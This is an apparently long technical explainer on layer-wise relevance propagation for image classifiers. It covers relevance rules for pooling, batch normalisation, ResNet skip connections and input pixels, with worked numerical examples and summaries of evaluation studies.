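Montavon, Bach and colleagues derived the proportional rule with deep Taylor decomposition, which expands each neuron's relevance around a point where that relevance is zero. For sum pooling, the derivation is exact if the output's relevance is a constant times the sum of the activations. Activations after a ReLU can't be negative, so their sum is zero only when all the activations are zero. Expanding around that point gives each pooled neuron a share of the relevance proportional to its activation.

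For max pooling, the derivation writes the output as the sum of the activations times the ratio of the maximum to the sum, and approximates this ratio as constant. The ratio, 4/8 = 0.5 in the example window, doesn't change if the activations swap places or all grow by the same factor. But if the activation of 2 rises to 3, the ratio falls to 0.44, while the maximum stays at 4. Montavon, Samek and Müller therefore advise people who train their own networks to prefer sum or average pooling, which fits the theory better. For networks with max pooling, they repeat the recommendation to share relevance in proportion to activation, because the heatmap then changes continuously with the input.

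The effect of removing the winner also gives some support to sharing. If the neuron with activation 4 were set to zero, the output would fall to 2 instead of zero, so winner-takes-all exaggerates how much the output depended on that neuron. But proportional sharing gives a quarter of the relevance to the two neurons with activation 1 together, even though they would matter only if both stronger neurons were set to zero.

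Montavon, Samek and Müller built a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs. For inputs of 4 and 2, the positive-only rule assigns them relevances of 3 and 1. A max-pooling layer computes the same function, but winner-takes-all assigns 4 and 0, and proportional sharing assigns 2.67 and 1.33, so the ReLU network's result falls between the two. The relevance therefore depends on how the programmer implemented the maximum, even when the output is identical.

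The case for the proportional rule rests on this theory and on continuity, not on an experiment that varied only the pooling rule. Neither *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* nor *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) isolates the pooling rule. The second paper assigns an LRP rule to every basic operation in a network and compares complete implementations on VGG-16. These studies don't show how much the choice matters in practice, but running both rules on a test set would show whether any conclusion changes. If the convolutions use the positive-only rule for its stability, proportional sharing is the natural choice for pooling, because winner-takes-all would bring back some of the jumps.

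### Average, sum and global average pooling

Average and sum pooling are linear layers without a bias. Every input in a window has the same weight, 1 for a sum and 1/n for an average of n inputs. This weight cancels when relevance is split in proportion to contributions, so both layers give the same shares. For the window above, a relevance of 8 is again split into 4, 2, 1 and 1. This time the shares equal gradient × input because the layer is linear.

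After a ReLU, all the contributions are zero or positive, so the pure rule, LRP-γ and the positive-only rule agree. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 can double the layer's relevance, because there are no negative contributions to offset the doubled positive ones. The stabilised rule treats sums and averages differently, because a fixed ε is larger relative to an average. With ε = 0.1, the example window keeps 98.8% of its relevance under sum pooling and 95.2% under average pooling. Zennit's built-in LRP composites avoid both problems by splitting relevance at these layers according to each input's fraction of the output.

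Global average pooling averages a whole feature map into one number. In ResNet-50, it comes just before the final fully connected layer and averages 7 × 7 maps, so it determines how the relevance of a class is first divided among 49 regions of the image. Dividing relevance equally would destroy the information about location. Dividing it in proportion to activation preserves that information but can still spread relevance widely. If a feature map has an activation of 5 at one position and 0.1 at the other 48, the strong position gets 51% of the relevance, and the other 49% goes to positions with almost no activation.

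If the final layer also uses the pure rule, the relevance of a position is the sum of its activations times their class weights, divided by 49. Apart from that factor, this is a class activation map, a coarse heatmap that many people use for such networks. Comparing the two is a useful check on the first two steps of the backward pass.

### Merging batch normalisation

Batch normalisation standardises each feature map during training, using the mean and spread of the current batch of images. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale g and adds a learned shift d. After training, the layer uses a fixed mean μ and standard deviation s for each feature map. If the convolution's output is u, batch normalisation returns

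y = g (u − μ) / s + d

Everything except u is now constant, so the layer is linear, and the convolution before it is linear too. One convolution can replace both:

new weight = (g / s) × old weight

new bias = (g / s) × (old bias − μ) + d

The example neuron has weights of 2, 2 and −3, which produce contributions of 3, 1 and −3.9 and a sum of 0.1. With μ = −0.9, s = 2, g = 4 and d = −1, batch normalisation turns 0.1 into 4 × (0.1 + 0.9) / 2 − 1 = 1. The merged neuron has weights of 4, 4 and −6 and a bias of 0.8. Its contributions are 6, 2 and −7.8, and with the bias they also add up to 1.

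The heatmap may differ even though the network's output is the same either way. The table shows how much relevance each of the three inputs receives if the normalised neuron has a relevance of 1 and each rule includes the bias in its denominator.

| Treatment of batch normalisation | Pure rule | γ = 0.25 | Positive-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged into the convolution | 6, 2, −7.8 | 2.34, 0.78, −2.44 | 0.68, 0.23, 0 |
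| Passed through unchanged | 30, 10, −39 | 3.41, 1.14, −3.55 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| Separate layer with the same rule | 6, 2, −7.8 | 0.68, 0.23, −0.71 | 0.15, 0.05, 0 |

The pure rule gives the same result for merged and separate layers because it equals gradient × input, and the gradient depends only on the function the layers compute. The other rules can give different results. When batch normalisation is a separate layer, its input contributes 0.2 and its constant 0.8, so the constant absorbs 80% of the relevance. In the merged neuron, the positive contributions are 6, 2 and the same 0.8 from the constant, so the constant absorbs only 9% under the positive-only rule.

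According to Zennit's documentation, some rules give a different attribution for two consecutive linear layers than for the equivalent single layer. Merging batch normalisation into the adjacent linear layer provides a common form, so that two people explaining the same function get the same heatmap. This doesn't make LRP independent of the implementation in general, since someone could still write one convolution as two.

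Passing relevance through a normalisation layer unchanged can go badly wrong, even though it looks harmless in the positive-only column, because training does not force the scale g to be positive. With g = −4 and d = 3, the example neuron still outputs 1, but the merged contributions are −6, −2 and 7.8, with a bias of 1.2. Only the third input now raises the output, and the positive-only rule gives it 0.87 after merging. If relevance instead passes through the normalisation layer unchanged, the rule uses only the original convolution and gives 0.75 and 0.25 to the two inputs that lowered the output.

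Even with a positive scale, the convolution's sum can be negative while the normalised value is positive, because subtracting a negative mean or adding a positive shift can raise the value above zero. The neuron then passes the ReLU and holds relevance, but a rule applied to the unmerged convolution divides that relevance by a negative sum. Merging the normalisation into the convolution fixes this as long as the denominator includes the new bias.

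Zennit merges the layers while it computes the attribution, then restores the original model. Its documentation warns against saving the model's parameters before then, because the file would contain the altered weights. Batch normalisation directly before a linear layer can also be merged, with its scale going into that layer's incoming weights and its shift into the bias, but a convolution with zero padding needs extra care in this case. A ReLU between the two layers prevents the merge. The logits before and after merging should agree to within rounding error, so comparing them is a quick test.

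In 2019, Hui and Binder proposed decomposing batch normalisation directly, without merging it into an adjacent layer. Any direct decomposition must specify how much relevance the mean and the shift should absorb. The table's last row is the simplest version and shows how much relevance a large constant can absorb.

### Local renormalisation in older networks

CaffeNet and GoogLeNet use an older kind of normalisation. A local renormalisation layer damps a neuron when neurons at the same position in neighbouring feature maps are strongly active. A typical formula is

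y_k = a_k / (1 + b Σ_i a_i²)^c

where the sum covers neuron k and its neighbours, and b and c are constants. Since the denominator depends on the activations, the layer isn't linear and can't be merged into a convolution. Bach and colleagues proposed ignoring such layers in the backward pass, and Montavon, Bach and colleagues did so in their experiments on CaffeNet and GoogLeNet.

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder et al., 2016) proposes an alternative rule based on a local Taylor expansion of the normalisation function. To see what such an expansion can add, let b = 0.25 and c = 1, and suppose the neuron has an activation of 2 and its only neighbour an activation of 1.

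1. The output is 2 / 2.25 = 0.89. With a silent neighbour, it would be 2 / 2 = 1.
2. At the actual activations, the derivative of the output with respect to the neighbour is −0.20.
3. Going from a silent neighbour to an activation of 1 therefore changes the estimated output from 1 to 0.80.
4. Scaling the two terms, 1 and −0.20, to a total relevance of 1 gives the neuron 1.25 and its neighbour −0.25.

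Ignoring the layer would give the neuron and its neighbour relevances of 1 and 0, so this expansion adds negative relevance for the neighbour's damping effect. Step 2 has to use the actual activations because the derivative is zero when the neighbour has zero activation.

Montavon, Samek and Müller report that the 2016 rule made explanations somewhat more selective than ignoring the normalisation layers did, meaning that the model's score fell faster when the features ranked most relevant were removed first. The result matters mainly for explaining older models, since batch normalisation has largely replaced these layers.

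### Adding two branches

A residual network, or ResNet, consists of blocks with two branches. The residual branch passes the block's input through several convolutions. The skip connection carries the input around them, usually unchanged. The block adds the two results and applies a ReLU to the sum. ResNet-50 has 16 of these blocks. Twelve have an identity skip connection, and the other four have a convolution in the skip connection because their input and output have different sizes.

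The backward pass has to split each neuron's relevance between the branches, propagate both parts down and add them where the branches began. Bassi and colleagues describe this addition as the standard LRP procedure for shortcuts. The split needs a rule too. Without one, software that reuses gradient code sends the full relevance down both branches, because the gradient of a sum with respect to each term is 1. The total then doubles at each block and can grow by a factor of 65,536 over 16 blocks. Additions are easy to miss because the model's code often contains only a plus sign, with no layer to attach a rule to. Zennit replaces these plus signs in the standard PyTorch ResNets with an explicit sum layer.

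Suppose a neuron adds 3 from the skip connection and −2 from the residual branch to get 1, and its relevance is also 1.

| Rule at the addition | Skip connection | Residual branch |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| In proportion to absolute values | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Pure rule | 3 | −2 |
| Positive-only rule | 1 | 0 |

If the residual branch contributed 1 instead of −2, the last three rules would all give 0.75 and 0.25. These rules differ only when the branches have opposite signs. Only the pure rule always preserves the equality with gradient × input, but its shares can be very large. If the branches contribute 3 and −2.9, they receive 30 and −29, and the same amplification can happen again at the next block.

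Splitting by absolute values keeps the shares moderate, but Bach and colleagues had rejected this formula for linear classifiers because it gives positive relevance even to an input that lowered the score. The objection is weaker here because the residual branch still has to split its share further. If the branch's −2 comes from contributions of 1 and −3 at its last convolution, the positive-only rule would pass the branch's share of 0.4 to the contribution of 1. That contribution did raise the sum, so its positive relevance is reasonable, but 0.4 is too much because most of the branch's absolute size comes from the contribution of −3.

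One could instead treat the addition and the last convolution as a single linear layer, following the same logic as merging batch normalisation. In this example, the skip connection contributes 3 and the residual branch contributes 1 and −3, so the positive-only rule gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Every neuron with relevance then has a positive sum, because the ReLU comes after the addition. The sum from the residual branch's last convolution alone may not be positive, which makes small values of γ risky there.

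### Even or proportional splitting

In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, Otsuki, Iida and colleagues compared splitting relevance evenly with splitting it by absolute values. They applied the positive-only rule to the weighted and pooling layers of ResNet-50 and passed relevance unchanged through batch normalisation. They also tested whether identity skip connections should receive any relevance, since they don't transform their input.

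The test used 1,000 ImageNet images. For the deletion score, Otsuki and colleagues set pixels to zero, starting with the most relevant, and measured the area under the class probability curve; lower is better. For the insertion score, they started with a blank image, added the most relevant pixels first, and measured the same area; higher is better. The combined score is insertion minus deletion.

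| Identity skips receive relevance | Split | Insertion | Deletion | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Even | 0.543 | 0.033 | 0.510 |
| Yes | Even | 0.553 | 0.036 | 0.517 |
| No | Absolute values | 0.543 | 0.033 | 0.510 |
| Yes | Absolute values | 0.563 | 0.018 | 0.545 |

When all the skip connections received relevance, splitting it by absolute values scored 0.028 higher than splitting it evenly. This benefit came from the identity skips, because the two methods scored the same to three decimal places when those skips received no relevance, even though the four blocks with convolutions in their skip connections still split it.

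Most of the improvement requires both including the identity skips and replacing even splitting, so it makes little sense to rank the two changes. Otsuki and colleagues conclude that including the skips matters more, because leaving them out of the best version lowers its score by 0.035, while switching it to even splitting lowers it by 0.028. But under even splitting, including the skips raised the score by only 0.007.

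The route relevance takes through the network may explain this. Suppose the residual branch supplies 10% of the absolute total at every block. Under the absolute-value rule, relevance passes through an average of 1.6 of the 16 residual branches, compared with 8 under even splitting and at least 12 if the identity skips receive no relevance. Each residual branch contains a 3 × 3 convolution that spreads relevance to neighbouring positions, so passing through fewer of them should produce a more concentrated map. The lower deletion score fits this explanation, as does Otsuki and colleagues' observation that the best version put less relevance on the background.

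The evidence for the absolute-value rule is fairly limited. The ablation was a single run on one pretrained network, without error bars, and it used only one rule for the convolutions. It also didn't include the pure rule or a joined layer at the additions.

In one version of the method, Otsuki and colleagues raised the combined score from 0.376 to 0.510 by rounding the heatmap to eight levels after LRP. This was almost five times the gain from changing the split. A 224 × 224 heatmap has about 50,000 pixels, so with eight levels, many pixels have equal relevance and the order in which they are removed is arbitrary. A score that improves this much when a heatmap loses detail may be measuring something besides the quality of the propagation rule.

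The comparison with other methods also doesn't show how much the treatment of skip connections contributed, because the full method includes rounding. The full method scored 0.545, compared with 0.371 for Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the last convolution layer, and 0.011 for an LRP baseline. Otsuki and colleagues checked 100 images and found that the relevance sum matched the predicted probability at three depths. This is a useful test of the code, but it can't help choose between the rows in the table, because they all conserve relevance.

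Lee and Millan Arias later adopted the absolute-value split for every addition in a network. Their method could process all 339 operations in ResNet-50, but they didn't measure how faithful the resulting heatmaps were. On a vision transformer, which also has skip connections, they ran a patch-blurring test like Gibaru and Nyiri's. Their method and AttnLRP, an LRP variant designed for transformers, both scored 1.46. They had tuned their rules to resemble AttnLRP's, so the tie shows that their implementation works but doesn't test the split.

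Lee and Millan Arias also point out a practical drawback of proportional splitting. Deep learning libraries don't store the two terms of an addition, because computing the gradient doesn't require them. Their software recovers the terms from elsewhere in the network, and on the vision transformer it used a peak of 1.6 GB of graphics memory, compared with 0.96 GB for AttnLRP. They attribute the difference mainly to keeping the full record of operations. Splitting the relevance evenly is simpler to program because it requires only the relevance. For ResNet-50, the absolute-value rule is still the better default of the two, given the ablation and the fact that even splitting ignores what each branch contributed.

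### Grid patterns from shortcuts that skip positions

Three of ResNet-50's skip connections shrink the feature map with a 1 × 1 convolution of stride 2, which uses only one position in every 2 × 2 block. Relevance returning through the shortcut can therefore reach only those positions, which leaves a regular grid in the heatmap. The grid correctly reflects that the other positions had no influence through that shortcut, but a reader could easily mistake it for a pattern in the photograph.

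*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* instead enlarges the shortcut's relevance map to the size of the block's input. It reports that artefacts appear when the contributions from the shortcut and the residual branch differ in magnitude, and traces most artefacts in an earlier study's heatmaps to the enlargement step. It therefore normalises the two sets of contributions before adding them, so that their total satisfies conservation. This puts the branches on a common scale but doesn't recover the positions that the shortcut skipped.

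Averaging can reduce the grid. For artefacts caused by large steps in the first convolution, Montavon, Samek and Müller suggest shifting the image by a few pixels in different directions, computing a heatmap for each copy, shifting the heatmaps back and averaging them. In ResNet-50, the grids from the three shortcuts repeat every 8, 16 and 32 pixels, so shifts of a few pixels will soften the finest grid but leave the coarser ones largely in place.

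## The first layer: rules for pixels

At the last step of the backward pass, the inputs are pixel values, not ReLU activations. Image files usually store each colour channel as whole numbers from 0 for black to 255 for white, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. Most networks then take normalised values, calculated by subtracting the channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Many of these values are negative, so a contribution may not have the same sign as its weight.

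A second problem, already seen with the pure rule, is that any rule that splits relevance by contribution gives none to a pixel with the value zero. In an image coded from 0 to 1, the zero pixels are black. After normalisation, they are the pixels of average colour, a dull grey, and black pixels can receive a lot of relevance. The network can do the same job with either coding, so it is odd for the heatmap to depend on the choice.

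Pixel values conveniently lie within a known range, from black to white, whereas ReLU activations have no upper limit.

### How much a zero can hide

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, used synthetic images of circular and square frames to demonstrate the problem with zeros. The network had to decide which shape covered more area. Frame pixels were 1 and background pixels were 0. The researchers then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases so that every prediction stayed the same.

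The frame pixels were now zero. Gradient × input and the LRP variants that split relevance by contribution in every layer gave the body of the frames no relevance and mostly marked their outlines. An LRP variant that split relevance equally in the lowest layers gave the same heatmap as before. Mamalakis and colleagues call the fault of giving zero-valued pixels no relevance "ignorant to zero input", but add that maps with this fault may be more informative when read as comparisons with an all-zero image. This reading works if zero means that nothing is there, as with rainfall, but less well for temperature, where switching from kelvin to Celsius moves the zero.

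Video games with black backgrounds raise the same issue. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) explained a network that plays the Atari game Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. They used a different rule, w², in the lowest layer because the black background has the value zero. Once the network had dug a tunnel through the wall, the heatmaps showed persistent relevance above the bricks, even while the ball was below them. Lapuschkin and colleagues interpreted this as the network's plan to keep the ball above the bricks. A contribution-based rule would have assigned no relevance to that empty space. However, some of the relevance there may have spilled over from nearby bricks, because w² does not take pixel values into account.

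### The box, w² and flat rules

Let x_i be the value of pixel i, and l_i and h_i the lowest and highest values it can take. All three first-layer rules have the form

m_ij = (q_ij / Σ_k q_kj) R_j

and differ only in q_ij.

| Rule | q_ij |
|---|---|
| Box | (x_i − l_i) w_ij if the weight is positive, (h_i − x_i) \|w_ij\| if it is negative |
| w² | w_ij² |
| Flat | 1 |

Papers often write the box rule in the equivalent form z_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻, where w_ij⁻ keeps its minus sign. Some call it the z^B rule. The flat rule is also called LRP-♭.

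Suppose the example neuron sits in the first layer and its three inputs are pixels with a range of 0 to 2.

| Input | Pixel value | Weight | Box term | Box share | w² share | Flat share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.3 | −3 | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

The third input gets positive relevance under every rule, although it lowered the sum by 3.9. Under the box rule, this makes sense as a comparison with the lowest sum that pixels in the range could produce, which is −6, with the first two at 0 and the third at 2. The actual sum of 0.1 is 6.1 higher, and the third pixel accounts for 2.1 of that difference because it is below its maximum brightness.

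For the same reason, a black pixel can receive relevance under the box rule. In the 0-to-2 range, a black pixel with a weight of −3 has a box term of 6, the largest possible for that weight. If the weight were positive, the term would be zero, since no other pixel value in the range would contribute less to the neuron's input.

None of these rules can produce a negative share, so any blue in the heatmap comes from negative relevance passed down from the layers above.

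### Deriving the box and w² rules from the range

Montavon, Bach and colleagues derived both rules with deep Taylor decomposition, which also yields the positive-only rule. Each derivation searches for a root point, where the neuron's sum reaches zero, and the two differ only in the direction of that search.

1. Choose a direction v and move the pixels from x to x − t v, where t is the distance travelled.
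2. The neuron's sum falls from z_j to z_j − t Σ_k v_k w_kj, so it reaches zero at t = z_j / Σ_k v_k w_kj.
3. As before, assume R_j = c_j z_j for an active neuron. The Taylor term of pixel i is the derivative c_j w_ij times the change t v_i.
4. Substituting t gives m_ij = (v_i w_ij / Σ_k v_k w_kj) R_j.

If the inputs can be any real number, the search for a root is unrestricted, and the natural choice is the nearest one. The shortest path to it is parallel to the weight vector, so v_i = w_ij, and step 4 gives the w² rule.

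When pixels are bounded, the shortest route can leave the permitted range. If all three of the example neuron's pixels were at 2, its sum would be 2, and this route would raise the third pixel to about 2.35, which is brighter than white. The box rule avoids this by moving toward the point in the range where the neuron's sum is lowest, with every positive-weight pixel at its lower bound and every negative-weight pixel at its upper bound. Then v_i is x_i − l_i or x_i − h_i, and step 4 gives the box rule. This route stays within the range, and it is certain to cross a root if zero lies within the bounds and the bias is zero or negative, because the lowest sum can't then be positive.

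For the example neuron, the box rule's root point is (1.475, 0.492, 1.311). All three pixel values change, whereas the positive-only rule would leave the third unchanged.

As with the positive-only rule, there may be no root if the bias is large and positive. For CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, Montavon, Bach and colleagues added the positive bias to the denominator, as if it were another input, so it absorbed part of the relevance. The earlier objections to deep Taylor decomposition also apply here because the search direction is still a choice, though with the box rule that choice is at least based on a fact about the data.

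The flat rule has no such derivation. According to Zennit's documentation, it is essentially the w² rule with every parameter set to one.

### Comparing box and w² on digits

Montavon, Bach and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor digit from 4 to 9. Pixels ranged from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white, and they kept all biases at zero or below during training, as the theory requires.

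Both rules conserved relevance exactly and put most of it on the right digit. Both produced blurred heatmaps, but the box heatmaps covered the whole digit and lined up with it, while the w² heatmaps were not perfectly aligned with the strokes. This fits the formulas, because the w² rule depends on the image only through the relevance R_j of the hidden neurons, while the box rule also uses each pixel's value.

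In the supplement to that work, the researchers acknowledge that heatmaps from the older LRP rules, which used a contribution-based rule in the first layer too, were sharper and showed less of the grid pattern that large filter strides produce. They left the explanation for later work. They compared the heatmaps by eye, and on the large networks they also changed the rules in the other layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the first-layer rule.

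For the flat rule, the filter grid can be calculated from the filter size and stride. CaffeNet's first layer has 11 × 11 filters that move four pixels at a time, so each pixel lies under two or three filter positions in each direction, or between four and nine in total. Even if the layer's relevance were uniform, some pixels would receive 2.25 times as much as others. VGG-16 has 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, so it has no grid away from the image border.

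### Computing the box bounds

The bounds must describe the values that the network receives, so they go through the same normalisation as the image. For a channel with mean μ and standard deviation s, black and white become

l = (0 − μ) / s and h = (1 − μ) / s

With the constants that most PyTorch models trained on ImageNet use, the bounds are as follows.

| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
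|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.485 | 0.229 | −2.12 | 2.25 |
| Green | 0.456 | 0.224 | −2.04 | 2.43 |
| Blue | 0.406 | 0.225 | −1.80 | 2.64 |

Zennit accepts each set of bounds as a tensor of shape (1, 3, 1, 1), with one number per channel. A safe way to get the bounds is to run an all-black and an all-white image through the model's own preprocessing code.

Wrong bounds don't cause an error message, and checking the relevance sum won't detect them because conservation still holds. The table shows how they affect the example neuron, whose true range is 0 to 2.

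| Bounds | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 (correct) | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 0 to 1 (too narrow) | 0.97 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| −10 to 10 (too wide) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 0 to 255 (unscaled) | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.995 |

If the bounds are too narrow, such as 0 and 1 for a normalised image, pixels outside them can get negative shares. If the bounds are too wide on both sides, the pixel values hardly matter, and the shares approach the sizes of the weights. The unscaled bounds are the worst of the three, because nearly all the relevance goes to pixels with negative weights, whatever the image shows.

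To check for the first mistake, one can set the relevance of every first-layer neuron to 1 and apply the box rule to a real image. If a pixel receives negative relevance, its value lies outside the bounds. The test does not detect the other two mistakes, so the bounds are also worth printing next to the values from the black and white images.

### Choosing among the three

The derivation implies using the box rule for photographs and the w² rule for unbounded measurements. Montavon, Samek and Müller recommend these choices as defaults. The Atari study used a different rule because its pixels ranged from 0 to 1 and the box rule would also have given relevance to a black background.

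*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) instead uses the flat rule in the first convolution layer of all its models, and describes this as established practice. The paper's reasons are that the rule makes the heatmap easier to read and independent of how the input was normalised, with little loss of fidelity. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tried all three rules at the input layer.

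Like the flat rule, the box rule is independent of normalisation, provided that the bounds are normalised in the same way as the pixels, because the scaling of the pixels and the matching change in the weights cancel. The w² rule is unaffected by a shift but not by a change of scale. If dividing a channel by its standard deviation halves its values, an equivalent network needs weights twice as large, so that channel's w² terms in the split become four times as large. This hardly matters for photographs, because the three standard deviations for ImageNet are almost equal, but it could matter a lot for a network whose channels hold wind speed and air pressure in their original units.

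The flat rule also erases differences between channels. This doesn't matter for colour photographs, since most people add up the relevance of the three channels anyway. Mamalakis and colleagues also explained a network that counts atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, from two wind components and the amount of water vapour. With the flat rule, the heatmap shows where the evidence lies but not whether it came from wind or moisture.

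### Using the flat rule in more than one layer

The flat rule can replace the rules of several layers at the bottom of the network, and the heatmap gets coarser with each layer it takes over. *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2016) describes this as choosing a cut-off point. Relevance follows the network's computations above that point, but below it depends only on each neuron's receptive field, the patch of pixels that can influence the neuron.

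In VGG-16, one flat layer spreads a neuron's relevance evenly over 3 × 3 pixels. Two flat layers spread it over 5 × 5 pixels, with 9/81 (11%) going to the centre pixel and 1/81 to each corner, because more paths lead to the centre. The table gives the patch size if the pooling layers in between also use equal shares.

| Flat convolution layers, from the bottom | Patch that shares one neuron's relevance |
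|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3 |
| 2 | 5 × 5 |
| 4 | 14 × 14 |
| 7 | 40 × 40 |
| 10 | 92 × 92 |
| 13 | 196 × 196 |

The input is 224 × 224 pixels, so using the flat rule in the first one or two layers smooths the speckle and leaves most edges visible. With four flat layers, fur and brickwork merge into patches. With seven, the map can show a head or a wheel as a region but not what it looks like. With all 13, the map retains hardly any information about location.

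A map of this kind needs no separate backward pass. Every feature map is treated alike below the cut-off, so only the total relevance at each position matters. One can stop at the cut-off, sum the relevance across feature maps and smooth the result. Summing also hides conflicts, because a position with relevance of 5 in one feature map and −4 in another looks the same as a position with 1 in a single map.

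### When a coarser map helps

Bach and colleagues compared fine and coarse maps for a CaffeNet retrained on the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard photo collection, and for a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patches of the image. The coarse maps showed the general area each classifier relied on, such as the lower half of a car or the face of a dog, while the fine maps showed the local cues. Both classifiers seemed to rely on hard edges more than on texture, for example the edges of cutlery for the class "table". In a photograph of a dog in snow, the fine map showed that the Fisher vector classifier responded to black pebbles that looked like eyes, whereas a coarse map would have highlighted only a patch of snow.

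A coarse map is useful for seeing which parts of an image the network relied on, especially if a person has to go through many images. Bach and colleagues suggest that in pathology, a low-resolution map could help an expert find malignant tissue in a large slide, and a high-resolution map could then help check the classifier's decision. They based all this on looking at examples and didn't test whether the maps help readers work faster or make fewer mistakes.

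Even coarse heatmaps can reveal a serious fault. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps spread the relevance of each small patch evenly over its pixels, yet they clearly highlighted the lower left corner of some horse photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that a source tag appeared there, and that about a fifth of the horse pictures had one. Cutting out the tag lowered the horse score, and adding it to a picture of a car changed the prediction to "horse".

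If the question is what the network responded to within a region, the flat rule should go no deeper than the second layer. Cracks, blood vessels and lettering can be only a few pixels wide, and using the rule in deeper layers merges them with whatever lies beside them. On their synthetic frames, Mamalakis and colleagues found that relevance maps had a correlation of about 0.7 with the known answer when the lowest layers used the flat rule, and 0.8 to 0.9 when they did not.

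### Why the flat rule fails in fully connected layers

The flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, works in a convolution layer because each neuron takes input from only a small patch, so its position still indicates roughly where the evidence was. If the first layer is fully connected, each neuron takes input from the whole image. For a digit image of 28 × 28 pixels, the flat rule then gives each pixel 1/784 of the relevance, regardless of the digit or the class.

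The flat rule has the same effect in higher layers. VGG-16's first fully connected layer takes 512 feature maps of 7 × 7 positions as input. The flat rule would give each position 1/49 of the relevance, and no rule in the layers below could recover which part of the image mattered to the class.

For fully connected layers, Bach and colleagues suggest that the w² rule might work instead, since the weights still distinguish the inputs. The digit experiment supports this, because its first layer was fully connected and the w² rule put most of the relevance on the right digit.

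## Assigning rules across the whole network

A composite gives each layer of a network its own rule. The first LRP studies used one rule for every layer, and later studies began to mix rules. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) describe mixing rules as a best practice that emerged tacitly, because the heatmaps looked better. The two composites that are now standard treat positive and negative contributions alike near the output, favour positive contributions in lower layers, and use a special rule at the pixels.

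### The ε, αβ and flat composite

| Layers, from output to pixels | Rule | Usual setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers | LRP-ε or the pure rule | ε far below 1 |
| Convolution layers | LRP-αβ | α = 1, β = 0 or α = 2, β = 1 |
| First convolution layer | Flat rule or box rule | Pixel bounds for the box rule |

Kohlbrenner and colleagues write the constraint as α + β = 1 and give only the value of α, so their "α2" means α = 2 and β = 1 in the table's notation.

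The fully connected layers need a rule that preserves the signs of the evidence, and there are too few of them for gradient shattering to do much harm. LRP-αβ suits the convolution layers, which are numerous enough for shattering to matter, but it does not suit the output layer, where a logit can be negative. The first layer uses the flat or box rule because pixel values can be negative or zero.

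The composite with α = 1 and β = 0 can produce blue regions, although using that setting throughout the network can't produce them for a positive logit. In the invented castle example, the pure rule at the output gives the battlements a relevance of 4 for "castle" and −2 for "church". The positive-only rule then passes the −2 down to the pixels without changing its sign, so the battlements tend to be blue in the church heatmap. If the output also used the positive-only rule, the battlements would get 3.6 for "castle" and 0 for "church", and the convolutions would receive none of the evidence against "church".

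### The composite for VGG-16

The second composite comes from *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and divides the convolution layers into an upper and a lower part. Montavon's code for VGG-16 gives the exact boundaries.

| Layers, from output to pixels | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | Pure rule | A billionth in the denominator, to prevent division by zero |
| Upper six convolution layers | LRP-ε | ε = 0.25 × root mean square of the layer's weighted sums |
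| Next six convolution layers | LRP-γ | γ = 0.25 |
| First convolution layer | Box rule | Normalised values of black and white |

The code uses γ up to layer 16, ε for layers 17 to 30 and the pure rule from layer 31. This numbering includes ReLU and pooling layers, so it doesn't match the 16 weighted layers that give the network its name.

Samek and colleagues give a reason for each placement. The pure rule closely follows the network's function and its gradient, so it works only at the very top, where that function is simple. The ε rule removes the relevance of neurons whose contributions are weak or contradictory, and they observed that it works well in fully connected layers and the topmost convolutions. Further down, so many nonlinear layers separate a pixel from the logit that it is hard to tell whether that pixel alone raised or lowered the logit. They consider it more practical to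 assign relevance to a group of pixels, which can be done by favoring positive contributions. The γ rule assumes non-negative inputs, but pixel values can be negative.

One explanation for the gain in stability comes from deep Taylor decomposition, in which each rule compares a neuron's inputs with a reference point. For the example neuron, with activations of 1.5, 0.5 and 1.3, the reference points are as follows.

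| Rule | Reference activations | Distance from the actual activations |
|---|---|---|
| Pure rule | 0, 0, 0 | 2.05 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.65 | 1.02 |
| γ = 0.25 | 1.33, 0.44, 1.18 | 0.22 |

A nearby reference brings fewer irrelevant differences into the explanation. This fits the smaller shares that ε and γ produce, but it doesn't determine where to switch from one rule to the next. By this argument alone, γ would be the better choice in the upper convolutions too.

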